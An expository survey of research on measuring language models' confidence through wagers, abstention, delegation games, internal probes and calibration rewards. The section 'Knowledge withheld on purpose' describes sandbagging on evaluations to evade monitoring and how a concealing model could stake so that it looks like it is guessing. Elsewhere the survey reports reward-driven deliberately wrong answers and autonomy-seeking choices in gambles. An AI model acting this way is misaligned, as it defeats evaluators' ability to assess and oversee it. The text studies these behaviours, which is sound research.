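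The worked example in the prompt may also have influenced the bets. The published prompt for the Metaculus questions illustrates the Kelly criterion with one bet, on "yes", while the prompt for the coin toss has an example for each side. If the example made the model favour "yes", the model would take the same side under both kinds of utility, and would contradict its earlier belief whenever that belief was below the price. The experimenters could test this by changing the example to a bet on "no". They could also ask for a probability in the same conversation as the bet, after the model has seen the price, and compare the two.

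Pal and colleagues accept that their measures may all fail to capture whatever guides a model's bets. They also doubt that a model has one fixed level of confidence to measure. They found similar mismatches without a market, for example when a user told a model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model would most readily give up the answers it was least confident in. GPT-4o mostly did this, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so much less reliably. Good calibration was a poor predictor of whether a model would act consistently.

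In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents bet on football matches at market odds. Claude mentioned the market in every forecast but bet against it 58% of the time, so a model that sees the odds doesn't necessarily follow them. Claude was also the only agent to lose money overall. The correlation between stake and confidence was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini, 0.53 for ChatGPT and −0.20 for Claude.

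A negative correlation can make sense at market odds, because the right stake depends on how far a bettor's belief is from the price. Under the Kelly criterion, someone who gives a team a 40% chance when the price is 20% should stake a quarter of her money. If she gives another team an 80% chance and the price is 78%, she should stake only 9%. Claude staked the most on unlikely outcomes that it considered underpriced, and these bets tended to lose. Its stakes may have accurately reflected its beliefs even though the bets were bad. An experimenter who wants to measure confidence by the size of a stake should therefore offer the same odds on every answer.

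### Contracts with a penalty for failure

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models bet on their own ability. Each model played a software contractor and received nine offers, each for a short programming task. If it accepted an offer, it had to write the code, earning $1 if the code worked and losing $1 if it didn't. It saw the outcome and its total profit before the next offer. The researchers chose tasks that either every model had solved or every model had failed, and mixed them so that each offer had a 50% chance of being solvable. A model that accepted every offer would earn nothing on average.

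Every model was overconfident and stayed so after repeated failures, but some still learned to earn money. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the offers, and its profits rose. It had raised its betting criterion, while its type 2 sensitivity, or ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, stayed the same. Raising the criterion works because a model whose confidence is even slightly informative gains by declining the offers it is least sure of. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit.

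Unlike the bets on Metaculus, the models' decisions fitted their stated probabilities well. For each model, Barkan and colleagues looked for a probability above which it accepted offers and below which it declined them, and let this threshold vary with the model's earnings so far. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. They were also higher than 50%, the threshold that would earn the most. The researchers call this risk aversion, and found less of it in models that were several dollars down, rather like the losing roulette players who bet more.

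The prompt may have produced both results. It included instructions to decline any contract the models were not confident of completing, and to become more cautious after accepting one and failing. The models may therefore have set a high threshold because they were following instructions. The prompt also required the probability and the decision on a single line, in that order. A language model generates each word based on the preceding ones, so its estimate could influence its decision. Pal and colleagues had their models state beliefs in one conversation and bet in another, which is a harder test of whether the beliefs and bets reflect the same confidence.

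Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the two questions apart and used newer models. They gave each model a table of past cases and asked how likely a new case was to be positive. In separate conversations, they gave it the same table and the penalties for the two possible mistakes, and asked whether to label the case positive. If the penalty for a wrong "positive" is three times the penalty for a wrong "negative", the model should answer "positive" only when the probability is above 75%. The researchers repeated the decision with nine different sets of penalties. The point where a model switches labels reveals its probability, much as the point where a person switches from her own answer to a lottery does in the list form of the matching probability.

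When Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 could reason before answering, they made consistent decisions with a single switch at least 95% of the time. The probabilities implied by their decisions were close to the ones they stated. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a single switch in only 82% to 90% of cases, and its implied and stated probabilities matched less well. Even when told the probability, it chose the better label only about 87% to 90% of the time, so part of its trouble was weighing the costs.

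These results suggest that language models need not have the mismatch seen in the older models. None of the seven models that bet on Metaculus is current, and most of them answered without the long reasoning that newer models do by default. But a probability that a model can work out by counting from a table is a special case, because the model will get the same figure each time it counts, whereas its estimate of a company's future revenue may change from one conversation to the next.

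### How models respond to risk

A model may place a low stake because it is cautious rather than because it lacks confidence, just as a person may. Researchers can measure its caution separately by stating all the probabilities, so that confidence plays no part. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount, which ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a model is cautious if it will accept a guaranteed amount below 10 instead, and the lower the amount it will accept, the more cautious it is.

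OpenAI's models have moved steadily towards the average. GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which is as close to neutral as a scale of whole tokens allows. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models increasingly just calculate the expected value. Older models were indeed closer to neutral when they could write out their reasoning.

Models also seem less loss-averse than the people in betting experiments. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated that models weighted losses 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily as gains. At even odds, the lowest and highest of these weights imply confidence thresholds of 47% and 61% for staking high, compared with 73% for the average participant in Fleming and Dolan's experiment. Most of the models still preferred a certain amount to a gamble with the same average payoff.

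The better models become at maximising their average gain, the less their stakes at even odds will reveal about their confidence. An experimenter can limit the total budget, as Todasco did, or measure the model's matching probability instead.

Newer models differ in their attitude to risk, however, and even a model that is neutral at low stakes can become cautious at high ones. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, four leading models became more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at $10, but at $10 million it accepted a guaranteed sum about 8% below the gamble's average value. For Claude Opus 5, the discount rose from 5% to about 15%, so it would take a guaranteed $8.5 million or so over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, hardly changed. The money was imaginary at every level,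 so the leading models were responding to the size of the stated amount. They may have learned this from human behaviour in their training data, or from later training that encourages caution when a decision has serious consequences.

It also mattered who was supposed to receive the tokens. The figures are the certain amounts at which each model gave up the gamble:

| Model | Tokens for itself | Tokens for a human | Tokens for another AI |
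|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Some models became more cautious again when the prompt said that the tokens would determine something else, such as how much computing power the recipient would get. Of the 20 reliable changes, 18 were towards choosing the certain amount.

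Sometimes a model turns down a gamble because of the prize. In one scenario, an AI system could accept a rule that let it make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. For similar offers, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol chose whichever option gave more autonomy on average. Claude Opus 5 took the 14 and wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. A model's explanation may not reflect what produced its choice, but the example shows why the prize in a bet should be neutral. If a model has been trained not to seek a prize, a small stake of that prize doesn't show how confident the model is.

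*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) proposes a general way to separate these influences, by first recording how risky a model judges a situation to be and then measuring how its decisions depend on that judgement. To interpret a bet made by a model like Claude Opus 5, an experimenter would have to take these measurements on the same kind of bet, with the same amounts and the same beneficiary.

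### Repeating the bet in other words

Experimenters can offer a model the same bet again with a single detail changed, in a new conversation with no record of the first. This is a big advantage over testing people, whose first bet affects their second.

Mikaelson and colleagues reworded their gamble in 37 ways that kept its meaning, such as by replacing "50%" with "5 in 10 times", and added irrelevant or uninformative sentences in 31 other versions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 gave practically the same answers across all these versions. The point at which Claude Opus 5 gave up the gamble moved by about 0.9 tokens, even excluding the most extreme fifth of the wordings. It also moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the model saw all the certain amounts together or one at a time.

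Those gambles stated their probabilities. Wording matters more widely when a model has to estimate the probabilities itself. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 how likely their own answers to 99 trivia questions were to be right. They asked several times, once with a paraphrase of the question and once by asking how likely the answer was to be wrong. Changing the wording moved a model's confidence across the 80% mark for between 4% and 9% of the answers. If a model staked high whenever its confidence was above 80%, that many of its stakes would depend on the wording. Some of the changes in Sonnet's confidence may be random, because the researchers could not turn off the randomness in its responses. Each model also gave only eight or nine wrong answers, too few to establish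 which wording works best.

An experimenter can also change who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models a multiple-choice question with an answer and asked how confident they were that it was correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Models were more confident when it appeared as their own, by an average of 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence from token probabilities, 18 when the model stated a percentage and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". The effect varied widely between models, and for stated percentages it was under 2 points in the larger Llama model and 35 in the larger Qwen model.

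The researchers attributed each of the four options to the model in turn instead of letting it choose, so three quarters of the answers presented as its own were wrong. A model that usually answers correctly has some reason to be more confident in an answer that seems to be its own, and this design penalizes that confidence more than ordinary use would. Still, the same answer to the same question is equally likely to be right whoever gave it, so a measure of confidence that shifts by 18 points with the speaker is partly measuring something else.

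In most betting experiments, the model bets on its own prediction, which is when its confidence is likely to be most inflated. Children who told an adult where Maxi would go before they bet may likewise have felt committed to their answer. An experimenter can check for this in a model by presenting its answer as a user's in a new conversation and asking for another stake at the same odds. If the stakes drop equally for right and wrong answers, attributing the answers to a user has only lowered the model's general level of confidence. If they drop mainly for wrong answers, the second set of stakes is the better guide to which answers to trust.

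## Comparing a model's choices with its stated and internal confidence

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in an answer in three ways. They can ask the model, which might reply "80%" or "fairly likely". They can look up the probability the model assigned to the answer's tokens, if the developer makes it available. Or they can let the model abstain or hand the question to someone else, and see when it does.

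If all three measures came from a single estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, they would rank a model's answers in the same order. The model would abstain mostly on answers it called doubtful, and those answers would have the lowest token probabilities. The numbers need not match, since a cautious model may abstain even when it is 70% sure. The models that bet on Metaculus questions often contradicted their own stated beliefs, but they had also seen a market price, which may have influenced their bets. Giving a model the option to abstain doesn't expose it to an outside opinion, so the comparison is cleaner.

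### Letting a model abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compares the measures in GPT-4o and three other models, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In the first phase, the model had to choose an option. The researchers recorded that option's token probability and rescaled it to match the model's accuracy on 1,000 other questions. In a separate exchange, they showed the model its answer and asked it to pick one of ten descriptions of its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

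In the second phase, they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer (all of them had one) and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its token probabilities from the first phase helped predict which ones. Each additional 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how easily a search would find relevant information. At 77% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer. That is close to the 73% at which the average person in Fleming and Dolan's experiment would stake high, although the warning in the prompt may have made the model more cautious.

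GPT-4o's abstentions were still a poor guide to its errors. It got 637 questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, it gave 300 right answers and 134 wrong ones, so its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 64% to 69%. Assuming its answers would otherwise have been the same, it kept 47% of its right answers and 37% of its wrong ones, a type 2 sensitivity of only about 0.26.

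Confidence might also predict abstention without causing it, so in the third phase the researchers intervened inside a model, Gemma 3 27B. A language model processes text in layers, and the long list of numbers each layer produces is called its internal activity. The researchers averaged this activity over 25 questions where Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and over 25 where the preference was weak. They then added the difference between the two averages to Gemma's activity on new questions to raise its confidence, or subtracted it to lower its confidence. Gemma normally abstained on 28% of these questions. It abstained on 7% with the largest addition and on 67% with the largest subtraction.

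The intervention is good evidence that this internal activity helps produce the choice, but weaker evidence that the activity represents confidence, because the two sets of questions differed in how close the model came to abstaining. The researchers may have found a pattern that changes how likely the model is to abstain, whatever the reason. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstain option to the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a choice. But the model abstains when the abstain option is the most probable, and their measure of the shift includes that option's probability. Much of the effect was therefore bound to be attributed to the shift.

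In the last phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase affected its choices about as much as the instruction did. It did not follow the instruction literally, since when it was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

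Stated confidence and token probabilities were only loosely correlated (0.3 to 0.4). In all four models, each helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the other. Stated confidence helped even though it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Token probabilities as confidence in perception

A token probability can predict accuracy without being an estimate of it. A model may favour an answer because the word is common. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for more specific signs of confidence in models that can process images. The models chose between two possible answers when comparing two patches or circles, or classifying a shape. The researchers measured the gap between the two answers' raw scores, from which the model computes their token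 probabilities.

Their main prediction comes from signal detection theory. When Clara's circles are easy to tell apart, her right answers rest on strong evidence and most of her mistakes rest on weak evidence. As the models' task gets easier, the gap should therefore widen for right answers and narrow for wrong ones. The theory assumes random variation, but these models respond to the same image the same way every time, so the researchers varied irrelevant details instead, such as the position of the shapes.

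The results matched this prediction for Qwen 2.5 7B on all three tasks, and for three other models with one exception, where the gap for wrong answers stayed level. The pattern also appeared when models judged which of two cities had more people, although Qwen was right only 62% of the time. It did not appear when models counted or looked for objects in blurred scenes. Answers with a wider gap were still more likely to be right, but the gap for wrong answers did not narrow as the pictures became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues leave the interpretation open because nobody knows how blur changes the evidence a model uses in these tasks.

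They also let a model withdraw its answers on the contrast task, telling it to abstain unless it thought an answer had at least a 60% chance of being right. The answers it kept were right 99.95% of the time. On 92% of trials, it made the same choice as a rule that abstained when the gap was small, whereas two unrelated rules that abstained equally often would agree on about 78%. But it abstained on 88% of trials, and its original answers on those trials had been right 91% of the time. The model was therefore good at ranking its answers but very bad at applying the 60% threshold. A researcher who treated its abstentions as guesses would conclude, by the guessing criterion, that it had a great deal of unconscious knowledge.

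### What stated confidence predicts

Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence often indicates whether it will stand by its answer more than whether the answer is right. A user who reads "90% confident" will take it as the chance that the answer is right. Models first answered a question and stated their confidence, without being told that a decision would follow. They then saw their answer again and chose either to commit to it, so that an imaginary user would see it, or to replace it with "I don't know".

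Kumaran scored each measure of confidence by how often it was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a wrong one, and how often it was higher for an answer the model kept than for one it withdrew. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Four models answered two sets of questions without reasoning first. In all eight combinations of model and question set, the confidence a model stated in words predicted whether it would keep an answer better than whether the answer was right, by 0.05 to 0.26. Token probabilities mostly predicted the two about equally well, and they predicted which answers were right better than stated confidence did.

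The difference would not be surprising even if stated confidence were an honest estimate of correctness. Suppose Clara stakes high whenever she is more than 70% sure. Her confidence predicts her stakes perfectly. However well calibrated she is, it can't predict her right answers perfectly, because some of the answers she is 80% sure of are wrong. Kumaran therefore removed from each measure the part that it shared with the other. If stated confidence were only a noisy version of the evidence in the token probabilities, the remainder should predict nothing. These are the median scores:

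| What remains of | Score for predicting right answers | Score for predicting commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probabilities | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remainder of stated confidence predicted what the model would do, but it had no consistent relation to whether the model was right. Kumaran interprets it as readiness to commit, but it could also be a mistaken belief about correctness. If Clara wrongly thinks she is good at judging large circles, she will state higher confidence and stake more when the circles are large. That part of her confidence is still a belief about whether she is right, but it will predict her stakes and not her accuracy. On either interpretation, agreement between a model's stated confidence and its choices is poor evidence that the confidence or the choices are accurate, because both may reflect the same error.

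Evidence from inside the models supports a common source. In Gemma 4 31B, internal activity just after the answer, before anyone had asked the model whether to commit, predicted the later decision with a score of 0.94 but correctness with a score of only 0.66. Kumaran also changed how often the model abstained by altering activity linked to stated confidence, after removing the part linked to token probabilities. This activity came from the first stage, when the model could not abstain, so the experiment avoids the main objection to the earlier intervention.

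In four models that reason before answering, stated confidence also predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. But token probabilities were no longer clearly better than stated confidence at identifying right answers. Stated confidence did better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two. A reasoning model has usually chosen its answer before writing it, so the answer's token probability may be close to 100% whether the answer is right or wrong.

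### The delegate game

When asked how confident it is, a model may imitate what people usually write about such questions. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) therefore tested for confidence without asking for it. The model played a game with an imaginary teammate, trying to get as many right answers for the team as possible. It first saw 50 questions and whether the teammate had got each one right. It could then answer each new question itself or delegate it to the teammate. A model that can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong should delegate those.

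A model could also delegate whenever a question looks hard, without using any information about its own abilities. To account for this, Ackerman first had each model answer all the questions outside the game, then measured how well its success or failure on each question predicted whether it delegated that question. The analysis controlled for the question's topic, length and share of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, how difficult people had rated it. Where token probabilities were available, the analysis also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

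Many of the models still delegated more of the questions they had got wrong, but the correlation between delegation and wrong answers was never above about 0.3. Ackerman found a stronger correlation, reaching nearly 0.5, between delegation and the uncertainty in a model's token probabilities. How difficult a question appeared often predicted delegation just as well, even when that appearance was misleading. Several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with a numerical answer, although they did better than average on those questions.

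In the main game, the option to delegate competes with the possible answers, so a strong preference for one answer can crowd out delegation even if the model makes no separate judgement about its confidence. Ackerman also controlled for this by having some models first choose only between answering and delegating, then showing them the question again if they chose to answer. The effect became smaller but generally remained.

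Delegation measured confidence better than asking the model did. Compared with its choices to delegate, the model's stated confidence followed the apparent difficulty of the question more closely and usually followed token probabilities less closely. Ackerman also tried a game without a teammate, in which the model could pass or risk one point at even odds. The apparent difficulty of a question influenced the model's choices more in this game than in the delegate game.

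Even a model with a useful sense of its own confidence may delegate too much or too little. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than both the model and the teammate would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. An interim report on the project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, attributes GPT-4o's poor result on short factual questions to delegating too rarely, and the poor results of two Claude 3 models to delegating too often. In the terms used for bets, these models placed their criterion badly, which is weak evidence about their type 2 sensitivity. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones tended to do better, so current models may well surpass them.

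### Right answers that a model does not give

A model may store a fact that affects neither its answer nor its confidence. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's internal activity. They measured knowledge by pairing every right answer to a question with every wrong one and counting the pairs in which the right answer scored higher. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if scores from its internal activity rank answers better than any scores based on token probabilities.

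One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B usually answered "BMW". The table gives the token probability of each answer, the probability of "True" when the model had to check the answer, and the probe's score:

| Answer | Token probability | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
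| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe detected 40% more knowledge on average than the best measure based on token probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

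The researchers compared the probe with only three other measures, so a better use of token probabilities might have found some of the same knowledge. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from some premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time. The gap between its raw scores for "YES" and "NO" still separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with a score of 0.89, almost as well as a probe, which scored 0.96. "YES" was always ahead, but by more when the conclusion was valid.

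Villuri and colleagues raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81% just by requiring a larger lead before counting an answer as "YES". Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The model was like Ben with a betting criterion of 70%, who staked two counters on everything even though he was more confident when he was right. In a larger model from the same family, the probe scored only 0.008 higher than the token probabilities.

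*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on three sets of knowledge questions. In all 36 comparisons, a measure based on the model's internal activity was worse than the model's own output at identifying right answers, by 3 to 26 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, a separate set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the internal measure did better in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41 points. These models seem to represent internally that a common belief is false but repeat it anyway, though the internal measure had no advantage in one of the larger models.

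The models in that study chose from a list of answers, while Gekhman and colleagues' models had to come up with the answer themselves. This may explain much of the disagreement, because a model can recognise an answer it fails to recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether models had stored a fact by giving them the Wikipedia passage that led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 supplied 95% to 98% of the facts in this setting, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts. The standard was strict, since a model had to answer four questions about each fact, two of them reversed. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

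According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), reasoning helps partly because writing down related facts can prompt the right one. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Much of what a probe finds may therefore be knowledge the model could use with a better prompt or more reasoning.

### From the child's eyes to the model's activity

A model whose internal activity favours the right answer while it writes the wrong one resembles the child who looks towards the empty box but names the full one. Looking is something the child does, so whatever she knows about Maxi affects her behaviour. Researchers read a model's internal activity with a probe that they build using answers they have marked as right or wrong, and the probe may detect information that has no effect on the model's behaviour. A stake that agrees with the answer is also less informative for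 a model than for a child, because the model generates its answer, stated confidence and stake in the same way, as text, while the child looks, speaks and moves counters in different ways.

Researchers could still adapt the counter experiment. They would collect multiple-choice questions that a model gets wrong and use a probe, trained on other questions, to separate those where the probe favours the right option from those where it favours the model's wrong answer. The two groups should match in token probabilities and stated confidence, so that they differ mainly in what the probe detects.

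The model would divide ten counters among the options in a new conversation that left out its earlier answer. A quadratic scoring rule would give it a reason to hedge, and bets with known chances, such as draws from a bag of marbles, would show whether it hedged.

If the model put more counters on the right option in the first group than in the second, the information would be affecting its choices, so the model would have weak knowledge that it could use. If it put equally few on that option in both groups but hedged on the marbles, the result would resemble what Ruffman and colleagues found in children. The researchers would need a second, independent probe to check the groups, because errors in the first probe would put some questions in the first group wrongly. They could also alter the activity that the probe detects and see whether the model placed its counters differently.

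An analysis in Kumaran and colleagues' abstention study comes close to this design. They tested whether Gemma 3's internal activity contained information about correctness that was missing from both its token probabilities and its stated confidence, and whether this information predicted abstention. It did not predict abstention (a score of 0.51). But the activity separated right answers from wrong ones no better than token probabilities did (0.59 compared with 0.62), so there was little hidden knowledge for the model's choices to reflect. This is like taking bets from children who did not look towards the correct box. Abstaining also shows only doubt about an answer, whereas counters can show which other answer the model favours.

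### Knowledge withheld on purpose

A model may also withhold an answer it knows. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring.

Like a person who lies, such a model will reveal what it knows through a bet only if it values the prize more than the concealment. Suppose it knows that B is right but has answered A, and it can stake between one and ten coins at even odds. Staking ten on B would win ten coins. Staking one on A would lose one coin but look like an honest guess. The model will stake one on A if concealment is worth more to it than the 11-coin difference.

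Offering a million coins instead of ten helps only if the model values them. Imaginary coins may be worth nothing to it, while a poor test result could affect how its developer trains or uses it. A very large prize may also make it more obvious that the bet is a test. The no-loss gamble has the same weakness, because a model that knows the answer can choose the coin toss and appear to be guessing. A low stake is therefore no evidence of ignorance, although a high stake on an answer the model had claimed not to know would be strong evidence of concealment.

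A model that is hiding knowledge can sometimes be detected from its answers alone. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that knows nothing will get about 25 right. A model that gets only five right must know enough to avoid the right answers. A more careful model would answer a quarter of the questions correctly, so its score would look like guessing.

Probes may be more useful here because they do not depend on the model's goals. However, researchers usually have to train them on questions the model answers honestly, and its internal activity may differ when it is concealing something.

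## Scoring rules and wagers as rewards for AI models

A prize offered in a prompt, such as fictional coins, can influence a model only if the model already acts as though the prize matters. Developers can instead use the payoff as the reward in training, so the model doesn't need to be told about it or want it. After many thousands of scored attempts, the model tends to respond in the ways that earned the highest average reward.

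Training raises a model's average score, so it favours the report that a risk-neutral person would give. Risk aversion, which distorts people's reports under the quadratic rule, is therefore much less of a problem in training. But a badly chosen reward does more harm in training than in a prompt, because the habits it produces persist in later conversations.

### How a point for each right answer teaches guessing

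Developers who train models to reason usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best answer to each of 100 questions has a 30% chance of being right, it scores 30 on average by answering them all and 0 by saying "I don't know" each time. Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models have many such facts to guess at, because details that appear only once in the training text follow no pattern that a model could learn.

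Tests of finished models reward guessing in the same way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular ones and found that nine marked answers simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. Their scores on 100 questions depend heavily on what a wrong answer costs:

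| Points lost for a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |

Any penalty above about 0.04 points for a wrong answer puts the newer model ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, though, that model would have scored higher by declining every question, because it was right on only 46% of those it answered. Neither model was told about these penalties, so the table shows how the scoring changes their ranking, and they might have answered differently had they known.

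### The penalty that sets a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a model's answer is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)c,

which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make this threshold equal to t, the examiner sets

c = t/(1 − t).

A wrong answer loses 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75%, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of 67%.) The same formula gave the threshold for a person who weighs losses c times as heavily as gains at even odds. An examiner can choose the penalty, but an experimenter has to estimate how heavily each person weighs losses.

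Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state the confidence threshold, t, in every question. If it is left out, a model that is 60% sure has no basis for deciding whether to answer, and a policy that suits one penalty will do badly under another. Stating the threshold allows one model to be the best at every threshold. Examiners can also vary t and check whether the model declines more questions as t rises, and whether its errors fall accordingly.

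Each such question shows only whether the model's confidence is above t. A developer who wants the model to report its confidence as a number can use a proper scoring rule as the reward, but has to combine it with a reward for being right.

### Why the scoring rule needs a reward for accuracy

Under the quadratic rule alone, a model loses (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one, where q is its stated confidence. It can avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The logarithmic rule has the same flaw, because it gives a score of ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 again loses nothing.

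Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, noticed this risk in earlier work, in which Xu and colleagues had trained models with the quadratic rule and Stangel and colleagues with a logarithmic one, limited so that no penalty was infinite. Damani and colleagues added a point for being right:

- reward for a right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- reward for a wrong answer: −q²

A model that reports its true chance of being right, p, earns an average reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

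If the penalty is too large relative to the reward for correctness, a model can score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose. When the quadratic penalty counts double, the average reward for an honest answer is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. A model that is 40% sure would score −0.08 on average by answering honestly and 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer. With a logarithmic penalty at full weight, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher on average whenever p is below about 65%.

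Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models do learn this. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open-weight model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. The table gives the share of right answers:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
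|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Accuracy and quadratic rule | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Accuracy and quadratic rule at double weight | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Accuracy and logarithmic rule | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Quadratic rule only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, where honest answers earned the least. On one set of mathematics problems, both of the badly balanced rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. A logarithmic penalty with about a fifth of the weight did not have this effect.

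Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The reward partly caused these answers, so they were not a reliable sign that the model lacked the knowledge. When trained for accuracy alone, the same model got more than twice as many hard questions right as it did with the double-weight penalty. Tan and colleagues give a condition that prevents the reward from having this effect: a right answer must never earn less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence.

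### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions of the same type, then tested it on new ones and on six other sets, including trivia, science and mathematics. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger bands counting for more. A calibration error of 0 is perfect. The last column gives type 2 sensitivity on the scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

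| Training reward | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks | Sensitivity, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
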